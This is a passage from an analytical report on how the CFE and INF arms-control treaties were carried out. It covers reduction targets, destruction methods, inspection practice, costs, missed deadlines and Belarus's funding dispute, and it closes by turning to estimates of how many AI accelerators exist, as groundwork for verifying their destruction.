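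Watson (2020), citing a Council on Foreign Relations report, gives the other total as "more than seventy thousand weapons systems" destroyed. That figure cannot refer to the 40 months alone. It may come from adding the conference's 58,000 to the 14,500 weapons that the Soviet Union promised to eliminate east of the Urals, which makes 72,500. "Destroyed" is also too strong, since states converted some of these weapons or put them on display.

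### Which countries made the cuts

*Residual Levels* breaks down the net fall by country. The eight countries below account for 87 percent of it. A plus sign means holdings rose.

| Country | Tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery | Aircraft | Helicopters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 3,846 | 9,027 | 2,646 | 1,638 | 179 | 17,336 |
| Germany | 4,109 | 6,420 | 2,679 | 462 | 31 | 13,701 |
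| United States | 3,909 | 2,725 | 1,119 | 176 | 199 | 8,128 |
| Romania | 1,592 | 1,098 | 2,471 | 135 | +1 | 5,295 |
| Ukraine | 2,102 | 1,784 | +136 | 640 | 1 | 4,391 |
| Czech Republic | 850 | 1,152 | 956 | 41 | 1 | 3,000 |
| Poland | 1,130 | 880 | 734 | 109 | +62 | 2,791 |
| Belarus | 1,137 | 840 | 29 | 55 | +3 | 2,058 |

Germany ranks second because it inherited the East German army's equipment at unification. Wallner notes that it met a substantial part of its reduction liability by selling or giving weapons to NATO allies. A few countries increased their holdings, including Greece by 599 weapons and Azerbaijan by 1,142.

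The Soviet share of the reductions was the hardest to assign. The Soviet Union owed 19,689 reductions when it broke up in December 1991, and the eight new states in the treaty area had no agreement on who owned its equipment. They divided the equipment at Tashkent on 15 May 1992. At a conference in Oslo the next month, the treaty members accepted that the new states' required reductions would add up to the Soviet total.

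In December 1992 the Soviet successor states declared reduction liabilities that fell short of what the Soviet Union had owed by 1,789 tanks and 819 armoured combat vehicles, although they exceeded it for aircraft and helicopters. Much of the shortfall was in the Caucasus and Moldova, where irregular forces held some of the equipment and retreating Russian troops had left wrecks that nobody would claim. Armenia and Azerbaijan, then at war with each other, wanted credit for weapons lost in battle, which the treaty did not allow. By November 1994 the gap was 539 tanks and 1,394 armoured combat vehicles. If Wallner's 95 percent is based on declared liabilities, counting these 1,933 weapons would lower it to about 91 percent.

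### The yearly targets

*Reductions* shows that the share of the work due in each period rose over the programme. The table converts the targets into daily rates, assuming a total obligation of 49,900.

| Period | Share due | Weapons due | Rate required | Rate achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 1992 to November 1993 | 25% | 12,500 | 26 a day | 41 a day over the first two periods |
| November 1993 to November 1994 | 35% | 17,500 | 48 a day | As above |
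| November 1994 to November 1995 | 40% | 20,000 | 55 a day | 34 a day |

The states seem to have met the first target as a group. The US General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, judged that the former Warsaw Pact countries had the technical ability to meet it. GAO's *Conventional Arms Control* (1993) reports that the larger countries had made all of the Eastern reductions, and that some states had failed to follow the procedures or had sent incorrect notifications. It adds that the group would have to speed up to meet the next two deadlines.

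By November 1994 the states had completed more than 70 percent of all reductions, beating the second target of 60 percent. This left them less to do in the last year than the schedule had assumed, and the pace dropped. By the end of March 1995 the NATO countries had finished 90 percent of their reductions and the Eastern countries 70 percent. The group as a whole missed only the third target.

### The sites and how fast they worked

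The CFE Treaty let states choose their own reduction sites, including army repair plants and contractors' yards, whereas the INF Treaty had named all 12 of its elimination sites in advance. According to *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspection*, a CFE state could carry out reductions at no more than two sites during the first 120 days and at no more than ten at a time after that.

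The protocol specified the damage required, and each state chose its own tools. States usually cut up their tanks, mostly with torches, though Poland preferred to drop an eight-ton wrecking ball on its vehicles. To cut up a tank, the crew removed the turret, welded the breech shut or cut through it, and severed the gun tube within 100 millimetres of the breech. They then cut away one of the mounts on which the gun pivots, two sections of the ring that holds the turret, and the parts of the hull that hold the final drives, which turn the tracks. An aircraft needed only two cuts through the fuselage, one in front of the cockpit and one near the wings.

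The records of individual sites show a wide range of speeds.

| Site | Weapons | Time taken | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dabrowa Gornicza, Poland | 43 tanks, smashed | 3 days, October 1992 | 14 |
| Wünsdorf, Germany | 100 armoured combat vehicles | 30 days scheduled, from August 1992 | 3.3 |
| Buccino, Italy | 632 American tanks, cut up | 28 January to 12 November 1993 | 2.2 |

The Polish figure covers one short burst, so the other two better show what a site could sustain. At those rates, 12 to 18 sites working continuously could have handled the average of 39 weapons a day across the continent. Thirty states could run ten sites each, so the limit on the number of sites cannot have held up the programme as a whole.

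It was not a serious constraint on Russia either, although Russia had the most to do. If Russia had run two sites for the first 120 days and ten after that, each would have needed to handle about 1.5 weapons a day to account for the entire fall of 17,336 in its holdings. A contractor's crew at Buccino worked faster than that. The busiest INF site, Saryozek, destroyed 2.1 missiles a day, so the CFE sites were not much faster than the best INF one. The CFE programme was faster overall because many sites worked at once and none had to stop between inspectors' visits.

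### How inspectors covered so many sites

States reduced their weapons in batches lasting 30 to 90 days, and had to notify the other states at least 15 days before each batch began. The notice named the site, the weapons, the units that had held them, the method, the airport or border post where inspectors should arrive, and the last day they could see the weapons intact. Inspectors from any other state could watch for the whole period, plus three more days. The owner could not refuse them, and there was no quota on visits.

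Inspectors rarely stayed to watch the weapons being destroyed. *Reduction Process at Buccino, Italy* describes the usual pattern, in which one team recorded the weapons' serial numbers at the start of a batch and left. A second team came at the end and matched the numbers on the wreckage to the first team's list. If a weapon lacked a reliable number, inspectors could put their own mark on it. Most American teams spent less than a day at a site. On his first such inspection, in Hungary, Lieutenant Colonel Thomas Fiser recorded the numbers of 14 howitzers in 20 minutes, but the whole visit, including checks of the site register and a signed report, took just over 12 hours.

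Inspectors saw little of the cutting. At the first American-led reduction inspection, at Wünsdorf near Berlin in August 1992, a team of nine from five countries recorded the serial numbers of 100 armoured vehicles, watched workers destroy two of them, and signed its report two days after arriving. The other 98 were left for a later team to check, according to *U.S. Baseline Reduction Inspections*. Two short visits thus covered 100 vehicles, whereas Soviet teams at the INF site in Longhorn had stayed for about a month each.

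NATO divided the inspections among its members through the Verification Coordinating Committee in Brussels, which asked for a country to lead each one. Other members could send people to join. Many governments declined to lead because of the cost. American policy was to agree to lead whenever asked and to put at least one American on as many teams as possible. At first, the Eastern states reduced weapons in small batches over 30-day periods, so inspectors had to make many trips for few weapons. Colonel Smith, of OSIA's European office, therefore recommended longer periods and bigger batches.

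Inspectors made 2,351 visits between the treaty's entry into force and November 1995, including checks on bases and depots as well as reductions. Simonet (2025) gives more than 5,500 for the treaty's whole life, so over two-fifths took place in the first 40 months. On average, Eastern countries received more than twice as many inspections as they carried out, and Azerbaijan, Georgia, Kazakhstan and Moldova carried out none.

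Under the CFE Treaty, a reduction counted even if no foreign inspector had watched it. To convert a tank, for example, the owner only had to make the required cuts and send a notification. Inspectors could examine the finished vehicle later but had no right to watch the conversion. For some losses, documents were enough. A state that lost a tank in an accident had to report it within seven days and send evidence, such as the investigation report, within 90. Each state could also use up to 200 combat aircraft as flying targets on similar terms. Under the INF Treaty, a missile normally counted as eliminated only after the head of the foreign inspection team had signed for it.

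Under the looser rule, NATO could miss the chance to verify destruction itself. In autumn 1993 an American-led team went to Trencin in Slovakia to confirm the destruction of 50 armoured personnel carriers, and learned that Hungarian inspectors had already checked 44 of them nine days earlier. The Slovaks had scrapped the remains, so the NATO team had no proof of its own. This had happened several times before. The treaty did not stop former Warsaw Pact countries from inspecting one another, and some of them were as curious about their neighbours' armies as about NATO's.

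NATO had already tried to discourage these inspections. In January 1993 it offered Eastern inspectors places on its own teams if they did not lead inspections in each other's countries, and it agreed to share its data on reduction inspections. By November 1995, 165 Eastern inspectors had joined NATO-led inspections as guests.

American team leaders recorded only four "ambiguities", the formal term for a doubt about compliance, in 110 reduction missions. All four concerned how the owner had presented the weapons. At Dabrowa Gornicza, the Poles had taken 43 tanks apart and stacked the pieces, which made them easier to move and smash. The Americans objected that they could not tell whether the pieces came from 43 tanks or from a store of spare parts. They recorded the component numbers, watched the smashing for three days and accepted the result. Poland later presented its tanks whole.

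### Who missed the deadline of November 1995

Each group of states was below its ceiling in all five classes on the day after the deadline. The NATO countries declared 57,194 weapons and the Eastern countries 73,619, against a ceiling of 78,800 for each group. Every NATO member had met its own liability. Most of the shortfall was in a few former Soviet states:

- **Belarus** still had 548 tanks, 446 armoured combat vehicles and 88 aircraft to reduce, after stopping work for most of 1995. Its foreign minister claimed that it had met 70 percent of its obligations, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Belarus Claims to Achieve 70 Percent of Arms Reduction Targets*.
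- **Azerbaijan** had 615 armoured combat vehicles and 58 artillery pieces too many. The war over Nagorno-Karabakh kept inspectors out of parts of the country.
- **Armenia** exceeded its limit by 65 armoured combat vehicles.
- **Georgia** made no declaration at all.
- **Ukraine** had nearly finished its own reductions by the autumn, but it said it could not eliminate the equipment of the Russian coastal defence division and marine brigade in Crimea. The Jamestown Foundation's *Ukraine, Complying with CFE, Seeks Withdrawal of Russian Ground Forces* describes the dispute.
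- **Russia** declared that it had met its liability. Wallner accepts this only if the Black Sea Fleet's equipment is left out, because Russia and Ukraine had not yet agreed on how to divide it.

The treaty set tighter limits for the northern and southern edges of Europe, known as the flanks. Russia broke these too, with more weapons in the Caucasus than it was allowed, partly because of the war in Chechnya. The members agreed in principle to shrink the flank zone and settled its new borders in May 1996.

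Several states had lowered their liabilities on paper by declaring surplus equipment as being for export, because the treaty did not count weapons awaiting export. Russia also listed several hundred weapons as due for removal from the treaty area, a category that did not exist in the treaty.

### The weapons east of the Urals

The treaty's biggest missed deadline was for weapons outside its area. In the last months of the negotiations, the Soviet Union moved more than 57,000 tanks, guns and armoured vehicles to bases east of the Urals, where the treaty would not apply. This was legal because no state had signed the treaty yet, but other states worried that Moscow could bring the weapons back quickly, and some said the move circumvented the treaty. The Soviet Union had also reassigned some weapons west of the Urals to naval infantry, coastal defence and other units that it claimed were exempt.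 Several countries, including the United States, stopped work on ratifying the treaty until Moscow dealt with both problems.

On 14 June 1991, Soviet representatives made two pledges to the Joint Consultative Group (JCG). One, which was legally binding, capped the equipment of the naval and coastal units and added the same number of weapons, 2,985, to the number the Soviet Union had to reduce, with half of them to be reduced east of the Urals. In the other, which was only politically binding, the Soviet Union promised that by the end of 1995 it would destroy or convert 14,500 weapons already east of the Urals: 6,000 tanks, 7,000 artillery pieces and 1,500 armoured combat vehicles. This was about a quarter of what it had moved there.

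Foreign inspectors had no right to visit these reductions. Instead, the Soviet Union pledged to make the evidence visible, and NATO countries relied on satellites to see it.

*Destruction Commitments East of the Urals* reports that Russia, which took on most of the pledge, did little in 1992 and 1993, slightly more in 1994, and then slowed again. In January 1995 the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency told Congress that it had serious concerns about the pace and proof of the reductions. Six weeks before the deadline, General Dmitri Kharchenko told the JCG that Russia could not afford to finish on time and asked for an extension to the end of 1998. He argued that the weapons were no threat because years in the open without maintenance had made them useless.

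Russian figures for the end of 1995, which the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Misses Another CFE Deadline* reported, show how far it had got.

| Class | Pledged | Done by end of 1995 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 6,000 | 1,264 | 21% |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 1,500 | 685 | 46% |
| Artillery | 7,000 | 3,453 | 49% |
| Total | 14,500 | 5,402 | 37% |

These figures are hard to check. Wallner reports that in the autumn of 1995 Russia had claimed 2,500 reductions out of 8,000 tanks and armoured combat vehicles. The later figures for the same two classes are 1,949 out of 7,500. The higher numbers may include some of the naval equipment, but without inspectors' reports there was no agreed record to confirm this. West of the Urals, there would have been serial numbers and site logbooks to trace a discrepancy of 551 vehicles.

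Russia missed its commitment east of the Urals, where inspectors could not watch, and this clearly made the results harder to verify, but the evidence does not show how much the lack of inspectors slowed the work. Russia's holdings west of the Urals, where inspectors could watch, fell by 17,336 in the same years, but that obligation was also legally binding, had yearly targets and concerned weapons close to other countries' borders. The eastern one had a single deadline and covered weapons that nobody expected to face soon. Money also mattered, since Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan and Turkmenistan blamed a lack of funds for missing the same commitment, and Belarus fell behind despite being open to inspection.

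At the review conference in May 1996, the other members accepted a new declaration in which Russia promised to finish by 2000 and provide documents as proof. Russia could leave tanks and armoured vehicles to rust in the open with their hatches and engine covers raised. Kharchenko had offered this as an excuse, and it was now an approved method. Other states could send experts, at their own expense, to look at the equipment before Russia scrapped it.

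Russia formally met the pledge in 2000, but only because the members had let it substitute armoured combat vehicles for some of the tanks. It still had to make up the shortfall in tanks, and finished doing so with Kazakhstan in mid-2003 (Lachowski 2008, *Conventional arms control*), 12 years after the pledge and seven and a half years after the original deadline.

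## What did the eliminations cost, and who paid?

Russia and Belarus blamed the expense when they missed their CFE deadlines in 1995. The Soviet Union had met its INF deadlines without outside money, although it had more than twice as many missiles to destroy as the United States. We can better judge how far cost delayed the work if we separate what owners paid to destroy weapons, what governments paid to inspect the work, and what the weapons had been worth. For the American INF missiles, destruction cost $128 million, and 13 years of monitoring cost about $490 million. The United States had already spent about $6 billion on the two newest types.

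### Destroying the missiles

The Army and Air Force spent $128 million to destroy 846 missiles in three years, or about $151,000 each, according to GAO's *Arms Control* (1991), an audit of how the United States carried out the INF Treaty. The Pershings accounted for 84 percent of that spending, according to Krass's *The Costs, Risks, and Benefits of Arms Control* (1996). That works out to about $267,000 for each of the 403 Pershings and $46,000 for each of the 443 cruise missiles.

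Destroying a Pershing cost nearly six times as much as destroying a cruise missile, because burning out the Pershing's motors took far more work than sawing up a cruise missile, and because the Army first flew every Pershing stage home from West Germany. Krass, a physicist who reviewed the costs of all the main arms treaties of the period, concluded that the type of weapon largely determines the price. Solid-fuel rocket motors cost far more to destroy than tanks or guns if the owner takes reasonable care to protect workers and the environment.

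Krass gives no cost for the Soviet side. At the American average cost per missile, eliminating the 1,846 Soviet missiles would have cost about $280 million. The actual cost was probably lower, because Soviet crews blew up most of their missiles in the open or launched them, and neither method needed test stands.

### Inspecting the work

The fullest estimate of what the INF Treaty cost the United States comes from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which analyses spending for Congress. Its *U.S. Costs of Verification and Compliance Under Pending Arms Treaties* (1990) used the INF Treaty as a guide to the cost of later treaties. The report came out about nine months before the last eliminations, so its figures combine money already spent with projected spending. The table gives these estimates as ranges, in millions of 1990 dollars.

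| Activity | One-time cost | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminations at US sites | 55–135 | |
| Eliminations at Soviet sites | 15–30 | |
| Baseline and close-out inspections at US bases | 10–55 | |
| Baseline and close-out inspections at Soviet bases | 15–25 | |
| Factory monitoring at Magna, Utah | 105–110 | 20–30 |
| Factory monitoring at Votkinsk, Russia | 45–50 | 10–20 |
| Short-notice inspections at US bases | | 1–10 |
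| Short-notice inspections at Soviet bases | | 1–2 |
| Planning and management | 5–15 | 5–15 |
| Research and development | 50–100 | |
| Total | 300–520 | 35–75 |

The largest one-time item was the monitoring site at Magna. Most of that money, reportedly about $100 million, went to securing communications in the surrounding area so that the Soviet inspectors could not eavesdrop. That was nearly as much as it cost to destroy every American missile. At Votkinsk, the Americans' X-ray scanner cost about $40 million, including development. The Soviets used no scanner at Magna, and many of their inspectors flew to the United States on regular Aeroflot flights.

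The United States spent roughly a tenth as much on watching the destruction of a Soviet missile as on destroying one of its own. CBO put the cost of one visit to a Soviet elimination site at $150,000 to $240,000. This covered 10 to 15 Americans for 21 days, another 21 days for preparation, debriefing and rest, and the flights. For the 129 teams that OSIA sent, that comes to between $19 million and $31 million, or $10,000 to $17,000 for each Soviet missile.

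When the United States was setting up OSIA in 1988, officials expected the agency to need more than $120 million a year, according to Harahan. By 1995 its budget was under $100 million, even though it was also working on several other treaties. That budget excluded about $30 million in pay for military staff.

Krass found that inspection had consistently cost less than predicted. The table compares CBO's estimates with later figures that Krass took from GAO and the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon.

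| INF cost to the United States | CBO estimate, 1990 | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying US missiles | $55–135 million | $128 million |
| Short-notice inspections at Soviet and allied bases, 1991–2001 | $10–20 million | $7.5 million |
| Monitoring both factories, per year | $30–50 million | $12.4 million |
| All monitoring over 13 years | $641–1,216 million | $490 million |

Arms control cost less than expected only because inspection did. The cost of destroying the missiles was near the top of CBO's estimated range.

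Differences in accounting explain part of the gap. CBO tried to measure the full economic cost, or what a private firm would have charged, and counted $250 a day for each service member. The later figures mostly left out military pay. Krass says such hidden costs typically add a few percent. But by his own figures, OSIA had $30 million of unbudgeted pay and a budget of less than $100 million, so the pay added more than 30 percent.

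Even so, unpaid salaries can't account for the whole difference at the factories, because the budget did include the wages of the contractors at Votkinsk. CBO had probably overestimated what the monitoring would need. Krass still doubted that the monitoring was worth the money, since it cost about ten times as much a year as all the short-notice inspections combined. The negotiators of START, the treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that followed, cut the number of monitored factories from five in the first American draft to one, partly because of the expense. Both sides later dropped that one too.

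None of these sums includes the satellites that searched for undeclared missiles. CBO estimated that one photographic satellite cost around $1.5 billion. The intelligence agencies refused to estimate how much of their work served arms control. Krass guessed that it took up no more than a tenth of the three main agencies' budgets, or about $1 billion a year for all treaties together. He thought the INF share was small, because it is easier to check that a whole class of missile has disappeared than to count how many remain.

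### What the missiles had been worth

GAO's *INF Treaty* (1988) reported that by the end of September 1987 the United States had spent $2.6 billion on the Pershing II and $3.45 billion on the ground-launched cruise missile, a total of $6.05 billion. That averages about $11 million for each Pershing II destroyed and $7.8 million for each cruise missile, including development, launchers and all other programme costs. Burning and sawing the missiles added about 2 percent to the cost.

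However, the government could not have recovered the $6 billion by keeping the missiles, so that money was not a cost of the treaty. The United States gave up the missiles' future use but no longer had to pay to keep them in service. The Defense Department expected to save $219 million in the 1988 budget year and $240 million in 1989. The Army alone expected to save $1.2 billion on the Pershing programme by 1995. CBO estimated much higher savings, of up to $1.1 billion a year, which is why Helms had asked for a second opinion.

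Even the lower figures come to $459 million in two years, which is within CBO's range for all the treaty's one-time costs. The Air Force also found more than $550 million worth of equipment it could use elsewhere, more than four times what both services spent on destroying the missiles.

Some of these savings were uncertain. GAO counted 16,701 posts that the treaty made unnecessary, but the government would keep paying the people in them if the services moved them to other jobs. Even so, the treaty saved the United States more than it cost, as both CBO and GAO concluded.

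By 1991 the missiles also had little military use. Krass argues that Gorbachev's reforms had made them worthless in Europe, so neither side had a reason to hide any. The comparison with AI accelerators is weakest here, because a weapon that costs money to keep and has no buyer is easy to give up, while an accelerator earns money as it runs.

### The CFE forecast and the bill

CBO also estimated what the CFE Treaty would cost the United States, two months before the signing. It expected one-time costs of $105 million to $780 million and annual costs of $25 million to $100 million. The range was wide partly because nobody knew how many American bases in Europe would close, or how much of that expense to attribute to the treaty. CBO assumed that the United States would have few weapons to destroy, so nearly all of the forecast cost was for inspections and preparing for them.

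After the first year of reductions, GAO's 1993 report on the treaty estimated that American costs would exceed $134 million in the first three years. According to Krass, the government spent $60.2 million in the 1992 budget year and $38.5 million in 1993, and GAO projected $36.2 million for 1994. The 1992 and 1993 figures include the cost of destroying American equipment, which the United States finished by November 1993.

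The bill was about a quarter below the low end of CBO's forecast, which comes to $180 million over three years ($105 million, plus $25 million a year). Krass concluded that the treaty would cost less than even the lowest prediction. But the forecast also covered reconnaissance flights over Europe, which had not begun, at $40–180 million to set up and $10–30 million a year to run. A separate agreement, the Open Skies Treaty, provided for such flights but was still not in force in 1996. Without the flights, the three-year forecast falls to between $110 million and $810 million, and the actual bill is near the bottom of that range.

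GAO expected inspecting other countries and escorting foreign inspectors to cost $10.4 million in 1994, less than a third of the $36.2 million total. Most of the rest was for data management, equipment, training and administration. OSIA's own figure for its CFE work that year was $8.6 million.

Inspection costs stayed low because visits were short, the United States shared teams with NATO allies, only American bases in Europe were open to foreign inspectors, and the work needed no highly trained specialists. GAO thought the United States could have saved more. American policy was to use every inspection right the treaty gave, and flying teams on military aircraft instead of commercial flights added about $3 million. GAO warned that its total was incomplete because agencies did not report all their CFE costs.

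The savings from smaller forces were far larger. Krass cites an estimate of $10–14 billion a year from bringing home 100,000 to 150,000 American troops, although he notes that many of them would have left Europe without a treaty.

### What it cost to destroy a tank

American accounts contain little information about the cost of destroying a single tank or gun because the United States destroyed only 643 weapons under the CFE Treaty. The countries that destroyed most of the weapons published few figures, often to support an argument. The table shows the costs implied by the available figures.

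| Source of the figure | Total | Weapons | Cost per weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBO forecast, 1990 | | Any CFE weapon | $5,000–20,000 |
| Belarus, request for aid | $33 million | 3,758 | $8,800 |
| Germany, whole programme | More than DM 100 million | 13,701 at most | At least $4,600 |
| Russia, east of the Urals | DM 30 million | 5,500 | $3,800 |
| Ukraine, August 1992 | | One T-54 tank | 7,000 roubles ($33–56) |

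The German and Russian totals come from Wallner. Germany's 13,701 is the net fall in its holdings, which includes weapons that went to its allies, so the true cost per weapon destroyed was higher. Wallner does not say exactly what Russia's DM 30 million covered. The table's figure for Russia is based on the assumption that it covered the 5,500 tanks and armoured vehicles Russia still had to destroy by its own count. The conversions use the approximate rates of the time, 1.6 marks to the dollar for Germany and 1.4 for Russia.

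Ukraine's figure comes from a public complaint by its deputy defence minister for armaments, General-Lieutenant Ivan Oleynik, a month after the treaty took effect. The Federation of American Scientists' *Cost of TLE Reductions* (TLE stands for treaty-limited equipment) reports that he put the cost at more than 7,000 roubles for a T-54 tank and more than 4,000 for an armoured personnel carrier. The rouble fell that summer from roughly 125 to the dollar at the beginning of July to about 210 at the end of August. At those rates, destroying a tank cost between $33 and $56. Belarus's average was some 160 to 260 times higher.

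The two countries had the same Soviet equipment, similar economies and the same rules to follow, so differences in the work can't explain a gap that large. Much of it comes from the exchange rate. In the summer of 1992 a dollar bought far more labour and fuel in Ukraine than in the West. Seven thousand roubles was roughly a month's average wage, a believable price for the labour of cutting up a tank. The general may also have been using prices from before the inflation of 1992, which would make his figure worth many times more in dollars.

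The two figures probably covered different things too. Oleynik was describing the cost of one tank and may have left out the cost of setting up the five reduction sites that Ukraine needed. Belarus's $33 million was a total for its whole programme, including aircraft. It was also a request to foreign governments, quoted in their currency, so Belarus had every reason to include all the costs it could.

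Oleynik's complaint would be hard to understand if destroying a tank had cost $50. A T-54 weighs about 36 tonnes, and that much scrap steel would have sold for more than $50 almost anywhere. His figures, multiplied by Ukraine's 2,450 tanks and 2,222 personnel carriers, come to 26 million roubles, or at most about $210,000 at the exchange rates of the time, a small sum even for a poor government.

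The other three estimates agree much better, at about $4,000 to $9,000 a weapon, even though they come from countries with very different wages. They fall within or just below the range that CBO had forecast. A few thousand dollars is therefore a reasonable figure for destroying a CFE weapon, about a tenth of the cost of destroying a cruise missile and one-fiftieth of the cost of destroying a Pershing.

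### Cheaper methods

Ukraine first tried to get the rules changed, petitioning the Joint Consultative Group (JCG) in December 1992 to allow cheaper ways of destroying weapons. Russia, Belarus and Germany joined it. Germany was one of the richest countries in the treaty, so poverty alone can't explain the complaint. The four countries thought the protocol prescribed the cuts in too much detail for states that had to destroy thousands of vehicles in 40 months.

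The JCG discussed the petition until March. In April 1993 Russia invited the other members to a military base outside St Petersburg, where warrant officers showed how they could disable a tank with less work. They disabled the final drive on only one side, since a tank can't manoeuvre with one track, and cut partway through the turret ring and the gun barrel instead of removing whole sections. The JCG accepted these methods after further discussion in Vienna.

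Germany proposed a new method for lightly armoured vehicles, crushing them in a large compactor nicknamed the "cheese slicer" or "cookie cutter". The machine worked well in field trials, and the JCG approved it in June 1993. The JCG also approved Poland's use of a wrecking ball on artillery, which had to leave the gun's parts visibly cracked or bent. Colonel Stanislaw Malinowski, who ran Poland's verification centre, called the wrecking ball "not very costly" but "very efficient".

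The new methods saved labour, which was most of the cost when crews worked with cutting torches, but the Federation of American Scientists does not report how much money they saved. The changes also weakened the standard slightly, because a tank with one intact drive and a partly cut turret ring is easier to repair than one cut up under the original rules. No member blocked them, presumably because governments judged that a repair would still cost more than the tank was worth, or at least would be easy to notice.

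The committee acted fairly quickly for a body that needed unanimity. The Russian demonstration took place about four months after the petition, and the committee approved the German compactor two months later. But by then crews had worked under the more expensive rules for most of a year, a quarter of the time they had.

Cost was also a reason for the 1996 concessions on Russia's weapons east of the Urals. Wallner notes that the rule allowing substitutes took into account how much money Russia had, and calls this a novelty in arms control.

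### Who paid

Under the INF Treaty, each country paid to destroy its own missiles, and the two shared the cost of inspections. The inspecting country paid its inspectors and flew them to an entry point in the host country, which then paid for their escorts, transport, meals and lodging. At the monitored factories, the inspecting country bought its own sensors, while the host built the fences, the roads and the inspectors' housing. Since each country was both inspector and host, neither had much reason to complain about the division.

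Under the CFE Treaty, too, each owner paid for its own reductions. This caused more trouble because the Soviet successor states were poor and had not chosen how many weapons the Soviet army left on their territory.

Belarus, a country of 10 million people, was the extreme case. It received 9,233 Soviet weapons when the successor states divided the stock in 1992, and it had to reduce 3,758 of them at four sites. Its economy collapsed in 1992 and 1993, and in June 1993 senior officials warned that they might not be able to meet the obligation. In November, General-Major Viktor Vakar, who ran the country's inspection agency, took the problem to the NATO committee that coordinated inspections.

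By then the JCG had made the work cheaper, and Belarus was asking the United States for a share of the Nunn-Lugar funds, which Congress had set aside to help former Soviet states dismantle nuclear and chemical weapons. The United States did not respond because it did not want to set a precedent for paying to destroy conventional weapons in all the successor states.

Belarus then proposed a CFE Treaty Support Fund to which all the members could contribute voluntarily. Only Russia and Ukraine actively supported the idea, and both were more likely to draw on such a fund than to pay into it. In March 1994 Belarusian officials said that if the economy did not improve they would have to declare force majeure, a legal claim that events beyond their control had excused them from the treaty.

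Later that month the US Defense Secretary, William Perry, committed $5 million each to Belarus and Ukraine for their CFE reductions. He pointed out that the United States had already granted Belarus $70 million and Ukraine $270 million under the Nunn-Lugar programme. Together, the new grants roughly equalled what the United States expected to spend that year on its own CFE inspections and escorts. The $5 million for Belarus was 15 percent of what it had requested and came to about $1,300 per weapon.

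This was enough to keep the work going through 1994. On 23 February 1995 President Alexander Lukashenko suspended all reductions, calling the cost "economically unjust". A few days later his deputy foreign minister, Valeriy Tsepkalo, said that Belarus would resume the reductions if it received enough money immediately. NATO countries protested formally, without effect. Nobody offered money, and the sites stood idle through the spring and summer.

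The German foreign minister, Klaus Kinkel, flew to Minsk in late August. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he left without making any commitments, and in September Belarus announced it would resume work but miss the deadline. Wallner says work resumed only in October, after Kinkel had given assurances of support and the first technical help had arrived. The two accounts are compatible if the assurances came after the visit. James Collins, an adviser to the US Secretary of State, also went to Minsk in October.

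On 17 November 1995, the day after the deadline, all 30 members issued a statement naming the countries that had not complied, including Belarus. Germany and the United States promised financial help. Ten days later Belarus gave the JCG a plan to finish by 26 April 1996. The members quickly approved it, but Belarus missed that date too.

### Was money the real obstacle?

Belarus was short of money. Its economy had collapsed, and Krass cites a report that it was spending 12 percent of its national budget on the aftermath of the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident. Destroying tanks brought no benefit the public could see, and Belarus had no say in the treaty's original terms.

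But the sums were small, and Belarus reduced many more weapons than its own estimate suggests it could have afforded. It still had 1,082 left to reduce in November 1995, so it had already reduced about 2,700, most of them before the suspension. At $8,800 each, this would have cost about $23.5 million, and Washington had committed only $5 million to the work. Belarus may have found the other $18.5 million during an economic collapse, but given how low local wages were, it is more likely that the work cost much less than Belarus had told foreign governments.

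Destroying the remaining weapons would have cost about $9.5 million by the same estimate. The November 1995 plan gave Belarus 151 days to reduce them, or about two a day at each of its four sites. The American contractor in Italy had worked at about that speed, so the sites could have finished in time.

Belarus had another reason to stop. It told the NATO countries that it would rather sell its surplus tanks than pay to destroy them. Destroying a tank meant giving up the money from its sale, so Belarus lost more than the cost of cutting it up. Wallner thinks that the high cost of destruction encouraged several Central and Eastern European countries to export their surplus, and points out that this disarmed Europe by arming other regions. The INF missiles had no such market, and the treaty would have banned any sale.

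The timing also points to bargaining. A few weeks after Lukashenko's announcement, President Boris Yeltsin threatened to leave the treaty unless other members relaxed the limits on Russian forces at Europe's edges and NATO gave up its plans to expand. The Federation of American Scientists argues that the two moves together forced heads of government and foreign ministers to deal with a problem that the treaty's committees had been handling. Two years of asking had brought Belarus only $5 million, but suspending work brought it a visit from Kinkel and promises of aid.

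Ukraine had complained about costs before Belarus did and received the same $5 million for a larger number of weapons, but it continued its reductions and had nearly finished them by the autumn of 1995. It had also received almost four times as much Nunn-Lugar money as Belarus. Congress had intended those funds for other weapons, but they may have made the Ukrainian government more willing to cooperate.

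Shortage of money therefore probably slowed Belarus down, but it does not explain why the work stopped completely for more than six months. Lukashenko's government seems to have used a real problem to get a better deal. The best evidence against this is that Belarus missed its April 1996 date and finished late, even though by then it had promises of aid and a schedule it had written itself.

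## How many AI accelerators are there, and what would count as destroying one?

The INF and CFE treaties both began with an exchange of figures that inspectors could check. No such figures exist for AI accelerators, because chip companies do not consistently disclose what they sell and no treaty obliges them to. The most detailed public figures come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that infers sales from companies' revenue, chip prices and analysts' reports. Its data imply that the main chip designers had sold about 21 million accelerators by late 2025, and probably 25 to 31 million by mid-2026.

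### The stock and the yearly output

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers chips designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. It counts physical chips and also converts them into H100-equivalents, based on Nvidia's H100, the most widely used accelerator of 2023 and 2024. A chip's value in H100-equivalents is its peak number of 8-bit operations per second divided by the H100's. Google's TPU v7 can perform about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

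The table adds up the central estimates that Epoch AI gives for each chip model and quarter.

| Year of sale | Accelerators (millions) | H100-equivalents (millions) | H100-equivalents per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.32 |
| 2023 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 0.56 |
| 2024 | 8.5 | 5.3 | 0.63 |
| 2025 (incomplete) | 9.0 | 11.2 | 1.24 |
| Total | 20.7 | 18.1 | 0.87 |

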